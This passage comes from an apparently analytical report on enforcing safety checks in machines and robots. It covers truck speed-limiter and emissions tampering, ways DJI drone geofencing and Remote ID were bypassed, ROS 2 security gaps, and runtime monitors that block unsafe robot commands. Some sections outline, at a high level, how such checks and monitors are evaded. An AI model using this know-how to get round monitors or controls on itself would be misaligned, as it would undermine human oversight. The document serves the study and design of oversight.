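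The results for slower roads raise doubts about the main finding. The researchers checked whether truck drivers made up for lost time by speeding on 80 km/h roads, where a limiter set at 105 km/h leaves them plenty of room to do so, and found no sign of it. Truck drivers' share of speeding faults there fell from 1.37 to 0.56 per cent, a drop of 53 per cent after allowing for other drivers, which was just short of statistical significance. This fall was nearly as large as the one in the main finding, though the limiter should matter much less on these roads unless most of the speeding trucks that crashed there were going faster than 105 km/h. Something else, such as stricter policing or safer fleets, may have contributed to both falls.

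A speed survey is in some ways more convincing. Over six weeks in the winter of 2015–16, officers measured the speeds of 1,139 large trucks on Ontario's major highways. Only 20.5 per cent were travelling above 105 km/h, and 105 was the most common speed. Of 47 large buses, which are not required to have limiters, 92 per cent were above 105 and the most common speed was 112. Neither sample was random and the bus sample is small, but limiters are the most plausible explanation for so many trucks travelling at exactly 105.

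#### The objection that limiters cause crashes

Collision data give little support to some truck drivers' argument that a limiter is dangerous because it prevents them from accelerating out of danger and causes faster traffic to hit them from behind. Other vehicles struck the truck from behind in 10.0 per cent of truck drivers' collisions before the law and 10.5 per cent after it. One of the drivers who make this argument, Gene Michaud, had set his limiter to 109.4 km/h and told a court that the law violated his right to security of the person. He won in 2012 but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in 2016.

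There is less evidence from other countries. Transport Canada's *Learning from Others*, an earlier study of Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, reported that British accidents involving heavy vehicles had fallen by 26 per cent since the 1992 legislation, but that none of the three countries had done research linking limiters to safer roads. Plonka and colleagues found only one earlier study that used crash data. In that study, the rate of crashes that a limiter might prevent was almost twice as high for American trucks without limiters as for those with them, but companies that choose limiters probably also take more care in other ways.

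The evidence makes it likely that limiters reduce speeding by trucks and the crashes it causes, but the size of the reduction in crashes is uncertain.

### How often people defeat them

According to the Ontario evaluation, officers stopped 496 trucks from Ontario and Quebec for speeding on 100 km/h highways between August 2014 and August 2015 and tried to read their limiters. The setting was the required 105 km/h in 239 trucks (48.2 per cent) and higher in 113. The reader displayed nothing for 138 trucks and six drivers refused the test, so the setting in those 144 trucks was not established.

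The 48 per cent figure covers only trucks that officers had stopped for speeding, so it is not the share of all truck drivers who tamper with their limiters. Suppose that 1,000 trucks pass, 50 of them speeding, and that 24 of the 50 have a compliant setting. Those 24 trucks are 48 per cent of the speeding trucks but 2.4 per cent of all trucks.

A compliant setting on a speeding truck does not prove tampering either. Some of the drivers, whom Plonka and colleagues describe as consciously defying the law, may have been going downhill, or driving a truck whose owner had changed the tyres and forgotten to update the radius. About 87 per cent of the 239 were travelling below 115 km/h, within the range the law allows for hills. But more than half were travelling at 110 to 114 km/h, the range a driver who knew about the threshold would choose.

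The figure may also be too low. Some of the 138 trucks that gave no reading may have had equipment to block the reader, and a tampered truck in slow traffic would not have been stopped. Multiplying the 48 per cent by the 20.5 per cent of trucks above 105 km/h in the winter survey would mean that roughly one truck in ten was speeding with a compliant setting. This is only a guess, because officers collected the two samples in different ways and at different times.

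Australian officials estimated that 10 to 30 per cent of heavy vehicles had tampered limiters, according to a Transport Canada study that does not explain how they reached the figure. Britain and Sweden reported that tampering was a problem but kept no statistics on it. The study found that drivers tampered with limiters to gain a competitive advantage. Truck makers were more optimistic, and Clarke did not believe tampering was common.

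#### Mopeds and diesel pickups

Among teenagers the rate seems to be much higher. *TUNE-IT?*, a research summary from Austria's transport ministry (BMK), reports that half the mopeds checked by police had been modified to exceed the legal maximum of 45 km/h. Many could reach 80 to 100 km/h, often with brakes and tyres that weren't designed for those speeds. The summary doesn't explain how the police chose the mopeds, and if they picked ones that looked or sounded fast, the true share is lower. Instructions and complete kits are easy to find online. Parents are best placed to enforce the limit, but most knew about the modification, and about three quarters knowingly tolerated their children breaking the law.

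The largest body of evidence concerns emissions controls, which the same engine computer manages. Diesel pickup trucks in the United States have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and software that turns on a warning light if they fail. Owners remove the filters and catalysts to save on maintenance, gain power or use less fuel. They also install a delete tune, a file that reprogrammes the engine computer so that the truck runs normally without the hardware and the warning light stays off.

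*Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimated that owners had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, roughly 15 per cent of those originally certified with the controls. The agency based the estimate on the sales records of companies it had investigated. It assumed one truck for each tune sold, because sellers generally lock a tune to a single vehicle.

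They stressed that this was not an estimate of how common tampering is, because it leaves out companies they had not investigated and trucks whose owners had altered the software but kept the hardware. In a later podcast, EPA (2023) suggested that the true rate could be as high as 40 per cent but admitted that no one really knows.

None of these numbers reliably measures how often people disable a check, but they all indicate that it is common, even for checks in firmware and where disabling them is illegal.

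### The case against hard-wired limits

In 2007, Canada's transport department asked truck and engine makers about making speed limiter settings permanent so that owners could not change them. Both groups opposed the idea.

The most convincing reason given for keeping speed limiters adjustable was maintenance. Owners legitimately fit different tyres and axles, and the computer then needs new values to calculate the speed correctly. If a manufacturer made the 105 km/h limit permanent but left the tyre radius adjustable, owners could get round the limit by entering a false radius. If the radius were permanent too, the limiter and the speedometer would both be wrong as soon as the owner fitted tyres of another size.

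The way the industry builds trucks was another obstacle. The Engine Manufacturers Association, which answered the same questions as Clarke, pointed out that its members finish an engine before they know which truck it will go into or where it will operate. They sell the same engines across North America and beyond, so a permanent limit for Canada would in practice apply to every buyer. Engine computers also store these settings in rewritable memory, and a strict ban on reprogramming would probably have made the existing hardware obsolete.

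A less strict option was for manufacturers to hold the password and approve each change. Clarke expected them to be overwhelmed with requests and sworn statements that they couldn't verify, and asked who would be liable if a value was wrong. The engine makers later estimated that each change would cost about $300 per vehicle, a figure that NHTSA and FMCSA quoted in their proposal.

The makers had an interest in the outcome, and some of their reasoning was weak. Both associations argued that customers had shown no demand for better security, but those customers were the owners who held the passwords. The engine makers also said that many other engine settings were accessible only to the manufacturer or authorised dealers, so they knew how to lock a setting. Some customers did want a lock. According to NHTSA (2011), the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, had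 asked for tamper-resistant engine computers that limited trucks to 68 miles per hour or less.

Regulators elsewhere did require some protection. Under a United Nations regulation that European countries apply, it must be impossible to raise or remove the limit on a vehicle in use, even temporarily. Seals or special tools must be able to protect the limiter's connections from interference, except for connections the vehicle needs to run. Those connections need no such protection because cutting them stops the truck, so nobody gains by it. Japan has a similar exception. Officials in Britain and Sweden still complained of tampering.

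The rules for e-bikes add a legal form of coupling. In the European Union, the motor of an ordinary e-bike must stop assisting at 25 km/h, and the technical standard, EN 15194, has contained explicit anti-tuning requirements since 2017. According to CONEBI's *EPACs that do not comply with the spirit of the EU standards* (2025), a position paper from the European bicycle industry, an e-bike legally becomes a motor vehicle if its owner defeats the limit. In most member states the rider then needs registration, insurance, a driving licence and a motorcycle helmet, and may not use cycle lanes. The modified bicycle still works, but if the modification is detected, its owner loses most of what made it convenient.

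TRL, a British transport research laboratory, tested 16 mopeds, motorcycles and similar vehicles for the European Commission, comparing tampered vehicles to untampered ones. It used the measured differences in emissions, safety and noise to estimate the most a countermeasure could cost and still be worthwhile.

For trucks, a second, independent measurement of speed would deal with the tyre problem better than a permanent setting. A satellite receiver can measure speed whatever the tyre size, so the computer could compare the two figures and flag a mismatch, and owners could still recalibrate. In 2007 the engine makers doubted that duplicate speed signals would justify their cost. Satellite signals can also be blocked or faked, and flight restrictions on drones have the same weakness.

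### Speed-limiter law in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 US proposal would have required speed limiters on new heavy vehicles but would not have required them to resist tampering. NHTSA and FMCSA were concerned about the cost to manufacturers and doubted that they could write an objective test covering every method of attack. They instead proposed making tampering detectable by letting inspectors read the set speed, the tyre and gear values, and the last two changes to each, with the date and time.

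A log like this would have exposed a false tyre radius that the Ontario reader did not detect. But it was so short that two more changes would have pushed the incriminating one out, although several recent changes might themselves have looked suspicious.

The two agencies estimated that a limit of 65 miles per hour, about the same as Ontario's, would save 63 to 214 lives a year. In July 2025 they withdrew the proposed rule and a 2022 plan to revive it, which had drawn more than 15,000 comments against and about 300 in favour. FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) gives the reasons. The agencies could not tell whether differences in speed between trucks and cars would cause more crashes than the limiters prevented. Automatic emergency braking might prevent many of the same crashes, and a national limit would in effect override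 states that let trucks drive faster. Tampering was not among the reasons. Trucking companies can still use the limiters in their engines.

Since 1 July 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order people convicted of reckless driving to install a device that prevents the car from exceeding the posted speed limit (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). They must do so for anyone convicted of driving faster than 100 miles per hour. The device sits beside the steering wheel and uses satellite positioning to determine which limit applies. Washington, D.C., also requires such devices after certain convictions. Maryland has passed a law for a pilot programme due to begin in October 2026, and Washington State's law takes effect in 2029.

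A speed limiter mounted on the dashboard is the kind of add-on that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered too easy to remove, and its users have a history of speeding. Virginia protects the device mainly by making removal risky. Under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, a certified device must minimise opportunities for tampering, record every attempt, and be able to send its data to the supervising commission within 24 hours of collection. Tampering is a Class 1 misdemeanour, punishable by a fine, jail or both, and the device carries a warning label to that effect. The driver may not use any car without a working device, including a borrowed one.

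The European Union's speed assistance for ordinary drivers is far more permissive. It has been compulsory in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it with the accelerator or switch it off until they next start the car. Because they can switch it off, drivers don't need to hack it, and those who leave it on still benefit.

### How far the comparison carries over to robots

The evidence from trucks supports Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's worry that people will disable a check if the machine works just as well without it, but it supports their remedy much less. The limiter is already in low-level firmware, and owners get round it by changing values that someone has to be able to change. An ethical substrate would have many more such values. On the hospital robot, they would include the list of authorised staff, the map, the contents of each drawer and the description of every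 new module. Someone could falsify any of these without altering the substrate.

Trucks also show that a check can be worth having even when a sizeable minority defeat it, depending on how much harm each disabled machine does. A truck travelling at 114 km/h instead of 105 carries about 18 per cent more energy into a collision, which is serious but doesn't cancel the benefit of all the trucks that stay at 105.

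Removing the emissions controls from about 15 per cent of diesel pickups, by contrast, more than tripled the pollution from all of them. The EPA calculated that the altered trucks, which numbered about 550,000, did as much damage to air quality as 9 million additional compliant ones, while the 15 per cent figure implies a total of about 3.7 million pickups. The hospital robot's speed rule is like a truck's speed limiter, because a few robots that move too fast make the corridors somewhat more dangerous. Its medicine rule is more like a pickup's exhaust filter, because one robot that opens its drawers for anybody could supply a great many people with morphine.

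The motives for tampering also differ. A truck driver gains a few kilometres per hour, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expected people to see far more value in removing the ethical controls from a military robot than in driving a car very fast. Tampering rates among truck owners, most of whom have a business to protect, are a poor guide to what a terrorist group would do with a stolen weapon. A limiter makes roads safer even if it works on only 80 per cent of trucks, whereas a governor that would stop 80 per cent of thieves fails if one of the others has the robot.

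## Flight restrictions built into drones

For about a decade, drones made by the Chinese company DJI would not fly near airports. DJI had stored a map of forbidden areas on the aircraft and programmed them to stay out, a technique called *geofencing*. This is the closest real example of what Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted, a rule about behaviour in the low-level software of a mass-market robot. The restriction was nearly universal, since DJI had 94 per cent of the consumer market in 2021, according to Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI’s DroneID*. Some owners found ways round it, and DJI ended it in Europe and the United States with a software update.

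### How a drone refused to take off

The flight controller, one of several processors in a DJI drone, reads the compass, motion sensors and satellite receiver, and sends instructions to the circuits that drive the four motors. Schiller and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that the flight controller also determines whether the drone can take off. It checks the battery and the motor circuits, then consults a database of no-fly zones stored on the drone.

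Let p be the position that the satellite receiver reports, and let Z be all the places inside restricted zones. The drone refuses to take off or to enter if

p is in Z

The drone also warned the pilot through a phone app when it was near a zone (Fortune, 2015). DJI was then working with the start-up AirMap to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. The set of zones Z therefore changed from week to week, and a drone needed a recent copy.

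Some people, such as a fire crew near an airport, have good reasons to fly inside Z. The drone dealer heliguy's *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions* explains that a pilot with permission to fly in a red "restricted zone" could ask DJI by email or online to unlock it. DJI's staff reviewed the request by hand before issuing an unlocking licence.

This rule is far simpler than what Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had in mind, because it needs only a position and a map, and no knowledge of what the pilot intends. An owner can still attack it in three places: the code that makes the comparison, the map Z, and the position p.

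### How owners got round it

DJI encrypts its firmware and signs it digitally, so a drone should install only software from DJI. Some owners leaked several of the encryption keys, and Schiller and colleagues confirmed that the keys worked. People can use these keys to read the firmware and look for mistakes in it, but they can't sign a version of their own. Hobbyists also documented many of the internal commands that change settings such as the maximum height.

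Running altered software on a drone requires a security flaw, and researchers found 16 in four of the five DJI devices they tested. Several gave root access, which could be used to disable geofencing and other limits. One allowed a radio chip's software to be changed after the drone had verified its signature, so the chip ran altered code. DJI fixed all 16 flaws, and Ruhr University Bochum (2023), where several of the researchers worked, corrected its press release, which had reported the repairs as unfinished.

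DJI's other defence was to keep drones up to date, because outdated software has unpatched flaws and an outdated map of the no-fly zones. It called its 2015 update of the zones "mandatory". In 2020 the security company Synacktiv criticised one of DJI's apps for updating itself outside Google's app store, and DJI replied that automatic updates helped to protect the no-fly zones.

People were still bypassing the restrictions in October 2026, when IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported that a modified version of DJI's control app was being sold for 3 to 10 yuan, at most about $1.50. A newspaper reporter tried it in a no-fly zone in Fuzhou. An unmodified drone would not take off, but one flown with the modified app, with satellite positioning switched off, flew normally. DJI warned customers not to download such software. Chinese law allows fines of up to 10,000 yuan and confiscation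 of the drone in serious cases.

Defeating a rule in firmware took skilled work, but once one person had packaged the result, everyone else only had to download it. The Fuzhou test suggests that the check could also be defeated without removing it from the drone. Without a value for p, the flight controller could not establish that the drone was in Z, and it apparently allowed flight. There is an innocent reason for this design, since a drone that required a satellite signal could not fly indoors.

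False positions can also work against the pilot. According to the RNT Foundation's *DJI removes drone geofencing in U.S. endangering us all* (2025), security teams have long protected sensitive places by transmitting false satellite signals that make the place "look like" an airport, so that DJI drones refuse to fly there. This works for the same reason that owners can evade flight restrictions with false positions, which is that the restrictions depend on position data that can be falsified.

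Newer drones seem harder to alter. DJI (2026) published the results of a five-month test of two models by OnDefend, an American security firm. OnDefend failed in every attempt to modify the firmware and found nothing worse than low-risk problems. DJI authorised the test, though OnDefend bought the consumer drones in ordinary shops.

Four months later, the Bosnian news site Mondo's *Otkriven ozbiljan propust na DJI dronovima* reported a flaw rated 8.5 out of 10 for severity in 16 DJI models, including one that OnDefend had tested. Anyone within Bluetooth range could change a drone's settings without a password, because the drone accepted most commands without checking that they came from a trusted device. Firmware that nobody can rewrite gives little protection if strangers can change its settings. The researchers did not manage to take over a drone's flight, there was no sign of real attacks,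 and the latest firmware fixes the flaw.

### The update that removed the blocks

On 13 January 2025, DJI began turning its American no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app displays an alert but the pilot can carry on. Operators received the change by connecting the app to the internet and clicking "Update" (DJI, 2025). The zones now come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries, including Germany and France, in January 2024, and extended it to the rest of the EU in January 2025.

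Among its reasons, DJI said that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years. It also maintained that the system had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That claim is hard to reconcile with a drone that wouldn't take off, or with the company's earlier argument that automatic updates protected its zones.

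Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reported that the critics included Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to install their own defences against drones. Others suspected that DJI was retaliating for American restrictions on Chinese drones, which DJI denied, according to *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* from AOPA, an association of American pilots. The timing supports DJI's denial, because the company had begun removing the flight restrictions in Europe a year earlier.

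Whatever the motive, this decision did more to disable geofencing than the hobbyists had. DJI signs its own updates, so it didn't need to steal a key or exploit a flaw. The RNT Foundation objected that the United States had left great power in the hands of DJI and the Chinese government. A hospital robot's manufacturer, in any country, would have similar power. It could replace the robot's speed limit with an on-screen warning in every hospital at once, and hospital staff might learn of the change from the release notes.

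In October 2026 DJI updated several old drones, including the Mini 2, which had not been updated for more than three years. Digital Camera World's *DJI is giving new life to lots of its older drones* reported that the official explanation for most of the updates was "Fixed some known issues". An owner cannot tell from those words whether an update repairs a restriction, removes one or does neither.

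Closing the update channel would be worse, because drones needed it to receive repairs for the Bluetooth flaw and the 16 earlier flaws. Requiring a second signature, from a regulator or the hospital, on any update that changes the rules would be a better protection. Arkin's governor similarly needs two people to approve changes to the laws of war. Ordinary repairs could still go out with one signature. But somebody must decide which updates change the rules, and the manufacturer knows the code best.

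### What blocking cost and what it prevented

Blocking sometimes delayed or prevented legitimate flights. American pilots who got instant approval from the FAA's automated system to fly near an airport still had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. DJI admitted that this was worst for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. DJI's zones around airports also followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's maps. The benchmark.pl article *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* reports that some drones in Europe would not take off from places outside any official restricted zone. A map error that would only trigger a needless alert in a warning system can ground a rescue team if the drone blocks flight.

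However, DJI's manual review caused the delays, not geofencing itself. If FAA approval had unlocked the drone directly, authorised crews could have flown at once and everyone else would still have been blocked. The official maps DJI adopted in 2025 would also have corrected many of the errors without removing the blocks.

There is much less evidence about what blocking prevented. Critics of the withdrawal pointed to a collision in January 2025, when a DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams damaged the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put the aircraft out of service. The collision happened days before the update, so it can't show what the update did. If anything, it counts against geofencing, which covered such light drones at the time and failed to stop this one. The drone's map may have lacked the temporary restriction around the fire, or the pilot may have bypassed it.

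DJI wrote that the change in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures. Later that year unexplained drones forced European airports to close and passed near military bases and nuclear sites. These sightings don't show whether the change increased risk either, because nobody has established who was flying the drones. Officials suspected Russia, and the settings on a consumer drone would be unlikely to deter a state that wanted to disrupt an airport.

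A better test is possible because DJI withdrew the blocks in stages. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, DJI removed them in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany in January 2024, in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and in the other EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could compare airport incidents in the first group with those in countries that kept the blocks for another year, much as Ontario's evaluation compared trucks with other vehicles.

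Until somebody does this, the case for blocking rests on a plausible guess about pilots. DJI designed the system to keep people from flying into restricted areas by mistake, and a block stops a beginner who overlooks a warning. The system probably prevented some such dangerous flights, but it did little to stop anyone willing to spend an evening looking for a way around it.

### Remote ID

Regulators in the United States and the European Union have chosen to identify drones instead of blocking them. *Remote ID* is a radio broadcast that identifies a drone to anyone nearby, roughly like a licence plate. In the American version, a standard drone must also transmit its own position and its pilot's at least once a second. Remote ID doesn't prevent a flight over an airport, but it can lead the police to the pilot.

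The American rule ties a drone's ability to take off to this broadcast. Under the FAA's *Remote identification of unmanned aircraft* (2021), a standard drone must test its Remote ID before each flight and must be unable to take off if the equipment isn't working. If the broadcast fails in the air, the drone only has to notify the pilot. Letting it keep flying is sensible, because cutting the motors could drop it on people below.

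The rule also requires tamper resistance, which American regulators declined to require for trucks. Manufacturers must design and produce the drone "in a way that reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with its Remote ID. The clause does not specify how difficult tampering must be or what kind of attacker the drone must resist. To comply, a manufacturer must follow an FAA-accepted method that includes tests, and file a declaration for each model and its serial numbers. The manufacturer must also pay for repeated independent audits, let inspectors in, and announce any defect within 15 days.

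The first test of the clause came when an industry standards body, ASTM, submitted such a method. It protected Remote ID by hiding certain items from the user's menus. In the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), the agency found this inadequate and added three requirements:

- The system must protect the broadcast message from being altered or disabled by any person.
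- It must use methods that make it harder to modify or disable any relevant part, physically or through software.
- The manufacturer must judge whether hiding the menu items is enough, and add other protections if it isn't.

No manufacturer can meet the first requirement if it is read literally, because "any person" includes an engineer who can alter the hardware. The second is more realistic. Neither specifies a technique. The FAA left manufacturers to propose the tests, and so avoided the problem the truck regulators had faced of writing one test for every method of attack.

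The rule's requirements for manufacturers do not apply to home-built drones or to most drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less. The owner of a home-built drone above that weight must generally still attach a separate broadcast module or fly in an area the FAA has approved. Engadget pointed out that pilots can switch Remote ID off on DJI's lightest models, which lost their geofencing in the same update. The drone that hit the firefighting aircraft was in this weight class and may not have been broadcasting, so the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means.

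#### What researchers found in DJI's own system

DJI had been broadcasting drones' identities since at least 2017 through its own system, DroneID, which it sold to police and airports along with a special receiver. Schiller and colleagues decoded the signal with ordinary radio equipment. The broadcasts were not encrypted, although DJI had twice told journalists they were, so anyone nearby could find the pilot. Bender (2022) independently reached the same conclusion in *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted*. The lack of encryption endangers pilots, particularly in a war, but it doesn't help anyone evade identification, and Remote ID is itself public by design.

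Falsification is the more serious problem for enforcement. DroneID took the pilot's position from the pilot's phone. The researchers used an ordinary app to give the phone a false position, which the drone broadcast without checking. In their published example, the drone is in Bochum and the pilot's coordinates are in Saint-Tropez, about 900 kilometres away. They also changed a drone's serial number and found a hidden command that replaced the broadcast values with the word "fake". DJI told them that outsiders should never have been able to use this command, and blocked it in its latest model.

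The radio link to these drones has a range of about 15 kilometres, so a simple distance check would have exposed the pilot who claimed to be in Saint-Tropez, but not one who claimed to be three streets away. The American Remote ID rule requires the transmitted position to match the pilot's real one, but a pilot with a reason to lie often controls the device that supplies the position.

### Europe considers blocking again

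The European Commission began to reconsider after the sightings of 2025. Its action plan of February 2026 proposed better maps of no-fly zones so that software could eventually keep drones out of them, according to The Straits Times' *EU eyes tighter registration, no-fly zones to tackle drone threats*. Officials also wanted to lower the weight threshold for regulation from 250 to 100 grams. They conceded that tighter controls would not stop people intent on causing trouble, but expected the controls to make legitimate flights easier to recognise.

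Current European rules require much less. According to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* (2026), a technical standard issued that year requires a drone to warn its pilot before it enters a restricted zone, but blocking remains optional. A pilot who receives no warning may still be breaking the law. *Zelená na mapě DJI neznamená povolený let*, published by the Czech site Centrum.cz in November 2026, explains that a flight may be prohibited even if the drone can take off, and that pilots must also check the national map.

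Mandatory blocking would need maps that a drone can read. Unmanned Airspace reported that since January 2026, DJI's drones with a European class label have relied only on the zones that national authorities publish, and that DJI has deleted its own older data. But a survey on the same site in September found that fourteen European countries, including Belgium, Italy and Poland, published no file of their zones that a drone could read. If a drone blocked flights only in the zones listed in such files, it could take off beside a Belgian airport.

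## What ROS can and cannot enforce

DJI could change the flight restrictions on most consumer drones because it wrote and signed their firmware. Other robots come from many manufacturers, but a large share of them run ROS. Mayoral-Vilches, after a decade in the field, wrote in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) that most robotics engineers use it. A governor that worked in ROS could therefore run on many kinds of robot. But anyone can modify ROS, and its designers deliberately made programs easy to add and remove.

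### Topics, services and actions

Besides topics, which carry streams of messages such as laser scans and speed commands, ROS programs communicate through services and actions. A *service* handles a single request and response, such as a query about whether drawer 3 is closed. An *action* handles a job that takes time. To send the hospital robot to a ward, one program sends a goal to the navigation program, which accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. The first program can ask to cancel the goal before the job finishes.

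ROS 2 builds an action from three services and two topics, although developers see a single channel, as Paltrinieri and Ferrando explain in *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026). The services submit a goal, cancel it and fetch its result, while the topics carry progress reports and status. A unique identifier connects all the messages about one goal.

Blocking a message doesn't always block the behaviour. A speed command that a governor blocks on a topic never reaches the wheels, but if the governor blocks an action's progress reports, the robot keeps driving and the program that sent the goal stops receiving updates.

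### Who may send a command

In ROS 1, the first generation of ROS, a program called the master helps programs that send messages find the programs that receive them. The master trusts every program that connects to it, according to Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project*. The ROS documentation warns that, by default, any device that can reach the master over the network can read sensor data, change settings and send commands that move the robot.

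In ROS 1, any connected program can bypass a governor. The documentation recommends a firewall or an isolated network, which keeps outsiders from connecting but does not stop a faulty or malicious program already on the robot.

In industrial robots, the computer running ROS sends target positions to the manufacturer's own controller. According to the same documentation, manufacturers provide no way to encrypt or authenticate that link, so an intruder on this part of the network could move a robot arm without sending any ROS messages.

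#### Identities, encryption and access rules

ROS 2 has optional protections, which developers set up with the SROS2 tools. Each protected program has a certificate, signed by an authority that the robot's developer or owner controls, and a matching private key. Before two programs communicate, each must prove that it holds the key for its certificate. They then encrypt their messages. A signed permissions file lists the topics each program may use.

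These rules could prevent the simplest bypass on the hospital robot, in which the planner sends commands straight to the wheels. The planner could publish speeds only on the topic that the collision monitor reads, and only the monitor could publish on the wheels' topic.

The separation works only if the planner and the monitor have different permissions. ROS 2 keeps a program's keys and permissions in a set of six files called an *enclave*, and several programs can share one. If the two share an enclave, the planner also has the monitor's permission to drive the wheels.

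According to the ROS 2 documentation, all of these protections are off until someone sets a master switch, even when all the right files are present. Even with the switch on, a program whose security files are missing or wrong still starts by default, but without protection.

If the program that drives the hospital robot's wheels starts unprotected, the collision monitor can no longer reach it, because protected programs communicate only with other protected programs. Any unprotected program can reach it. ROS 2 has a strict setting that prevents the faulty program from starting, and a robot with a governor needs that setting. But when a robot won't move after an update, a technician may be tempted to get it going again by turning off the master security switch.

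*Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, Smereka and colleagues, 2018) found that encryption nearly doubled message delay in some cases and cut the amount of data sent by almost half. The tests used one of the first ROS 2 releases, so the figures are weak evidence about current software, but early slowdowns like these gave developers a reason to leave the protections off.

Many developers seem to neglect security. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of ROS users in which 73 per cent thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots and only 26 per cent had invested at all. They blame this partly on tools that are hard to use. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that military forces use for reconnaissance. Its internal router reportedly assigns a network address to any device plugged into it, and its ROS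 2 software often runs without authentication, so anyone with physical access to the robot may be able to control it.

ROS 2's protections, even when turned on, do not fully contain a program that the owner has admitted. Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, showed that such a program could escape its access limits without root access, and the ROS 2 developers acknowledged their report. This matters because robots often run other people's code. Of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined, 45 used packages from outside developers.

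#### Confinement by the kernel

ROS 2's access rules apply only to ROS messages. A planner that opens the robot's connection to the motor controllers can send them commands directly without breaking those rules.

The Linux kernel can prevent this with AppArmor, a feature that gives each program a profile listing the files and other resources it may use and blocks access to everything else. On the hospital robot, only the motor driver's profile would include the connection to the motors. SROS, an experimental security project for ROS 1, combined AppArmor profiles with certificates and encryption.

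Someone has to write a profile for each program and update it when the program changes. This work is easiest to justify for modules from outside suppliers, such as the empathy module COLT in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's story. ROS 2's threat model recommends that a robot's trusted programs not trust such modules, and that the modules not trust each other.

### A monitor between sender and receiver

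Access rules determine which program may send a command, but not whether a particular command is acceptable. Judging the command itself requires a monitor that examines the messages. ROSMonitoring, a research tool first published in 2020, generates such monitors without changes to the programs that send and receive them.

The developer lists the channels to watch in a configuration file. ROSMonitoring then generates a monitor and renames the channels so that messages pass through it. The monitor converts each message into a text record and sends it to a separate program, the *oracle*, which contains the rules and returns a verdict. The monitor then forwards or blocks the message. It can also just keep a log, which would provide evidence of tampering if the log itself were protected.

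Because the oracle is separate, engineers can write its rules in whichever formal language suits them. The monitor also works regardless of how the robot chose a command, so it could check goals from an AI model as well as from a route planner.

The original ROSMonitoring handled only topics. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) added support for services and a way to sort messages from different topics into the order they were published. Order matters for a rule such as "never open a drawer before the badge check", because a monitor that received the two messages in the wrong order would report a violation that never happened.

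#### Rejecting and cancelling goals

In November 2026 Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended ROSMonitoring to actions. Their monitor checks a goal twice before the robot's other programs treat it as accepted:

1. When a program submits a goal, the monitor sends the request to the oracle. If the request breaks a rule, the monitor returns a rejection, and the goal never reaches the program that would carry it out. It cannot just discard the request, because the sender would keep waiting for a response.
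2. If the request passes, the monitor forwards it and sends the server's answer to the oracle. If the server has accepted the goal but the oracle now finds a violation, the monitor cancels the goal and tells the sender that it was rejected.

The monitor can also cancel a goal later if a progress report or status message breaks a rule. This is weaker than the first check because the robot may already be moving.

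Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried the monitor on a simulated robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper. Nav2 drove the wheels and a separate package, MoveIt 2, planned the arm's movements, and neither had full information about what the other was doing. The rules were that the robot could start driving only with its arm folded or in a safe carrying position, and that it could not start moving the arm or open the gripper while driving. In symbols, the last rule is

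G(gripper_open_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active)

where G means "at every moment".

In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box five metres and received a command to open its gripper after two metres. It dropped the box when the monitor was absent, but with the monitor it kept its grip and continued to its destination. In the other scenario, the monitor blocked an arm movement while the robot kept driving. The mechanism worked in these two representative cases, but no run tested an attempt to start driving with the arm in an unsafe position or an attempt to get round the monitor.

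A hospital could use the same pattern to enforce a rule that drawers stay shut while the robot is moving. It would need to take care with rules about cancellation, because the monitor can also refuse requests to cancel a goal. A badly written or altered rule could stop a nurse from cancelling a delivery.

#### The cost of checking

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay with an artificial task in which a program computed short lists of numbers. They tested 7,600 workload combinations, each five times with the monitor and five times without. The monitored runs typically took 6.5 times as long. In the largest test, with 400 goals, the monitor increased the time from 0.9 to 8.8 seconds.

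These ratios overstate how much the monitor would slow a delivery robot, because the test task finished almost instantly and checking took up most of the time. With one pair of programs, the monitor added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per goal for the typical list lengths plotted, and the largest test works out at about 20 milliseconds. Delays this short would not be noticeable on a two-minute trip to a ward.

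The oracle in these tests approved everything without evaluating a rule. Evaluating real rules would take longer, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's theorem prover would take much longer. The monitor also waits for each verdict, and all its channels share one connection to the oracle, so a slow decision about a drawer could delay a decision about the wheels. The tests ran only one goal at a time and did not measure this delay.

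### Which rules a monitor can enforce

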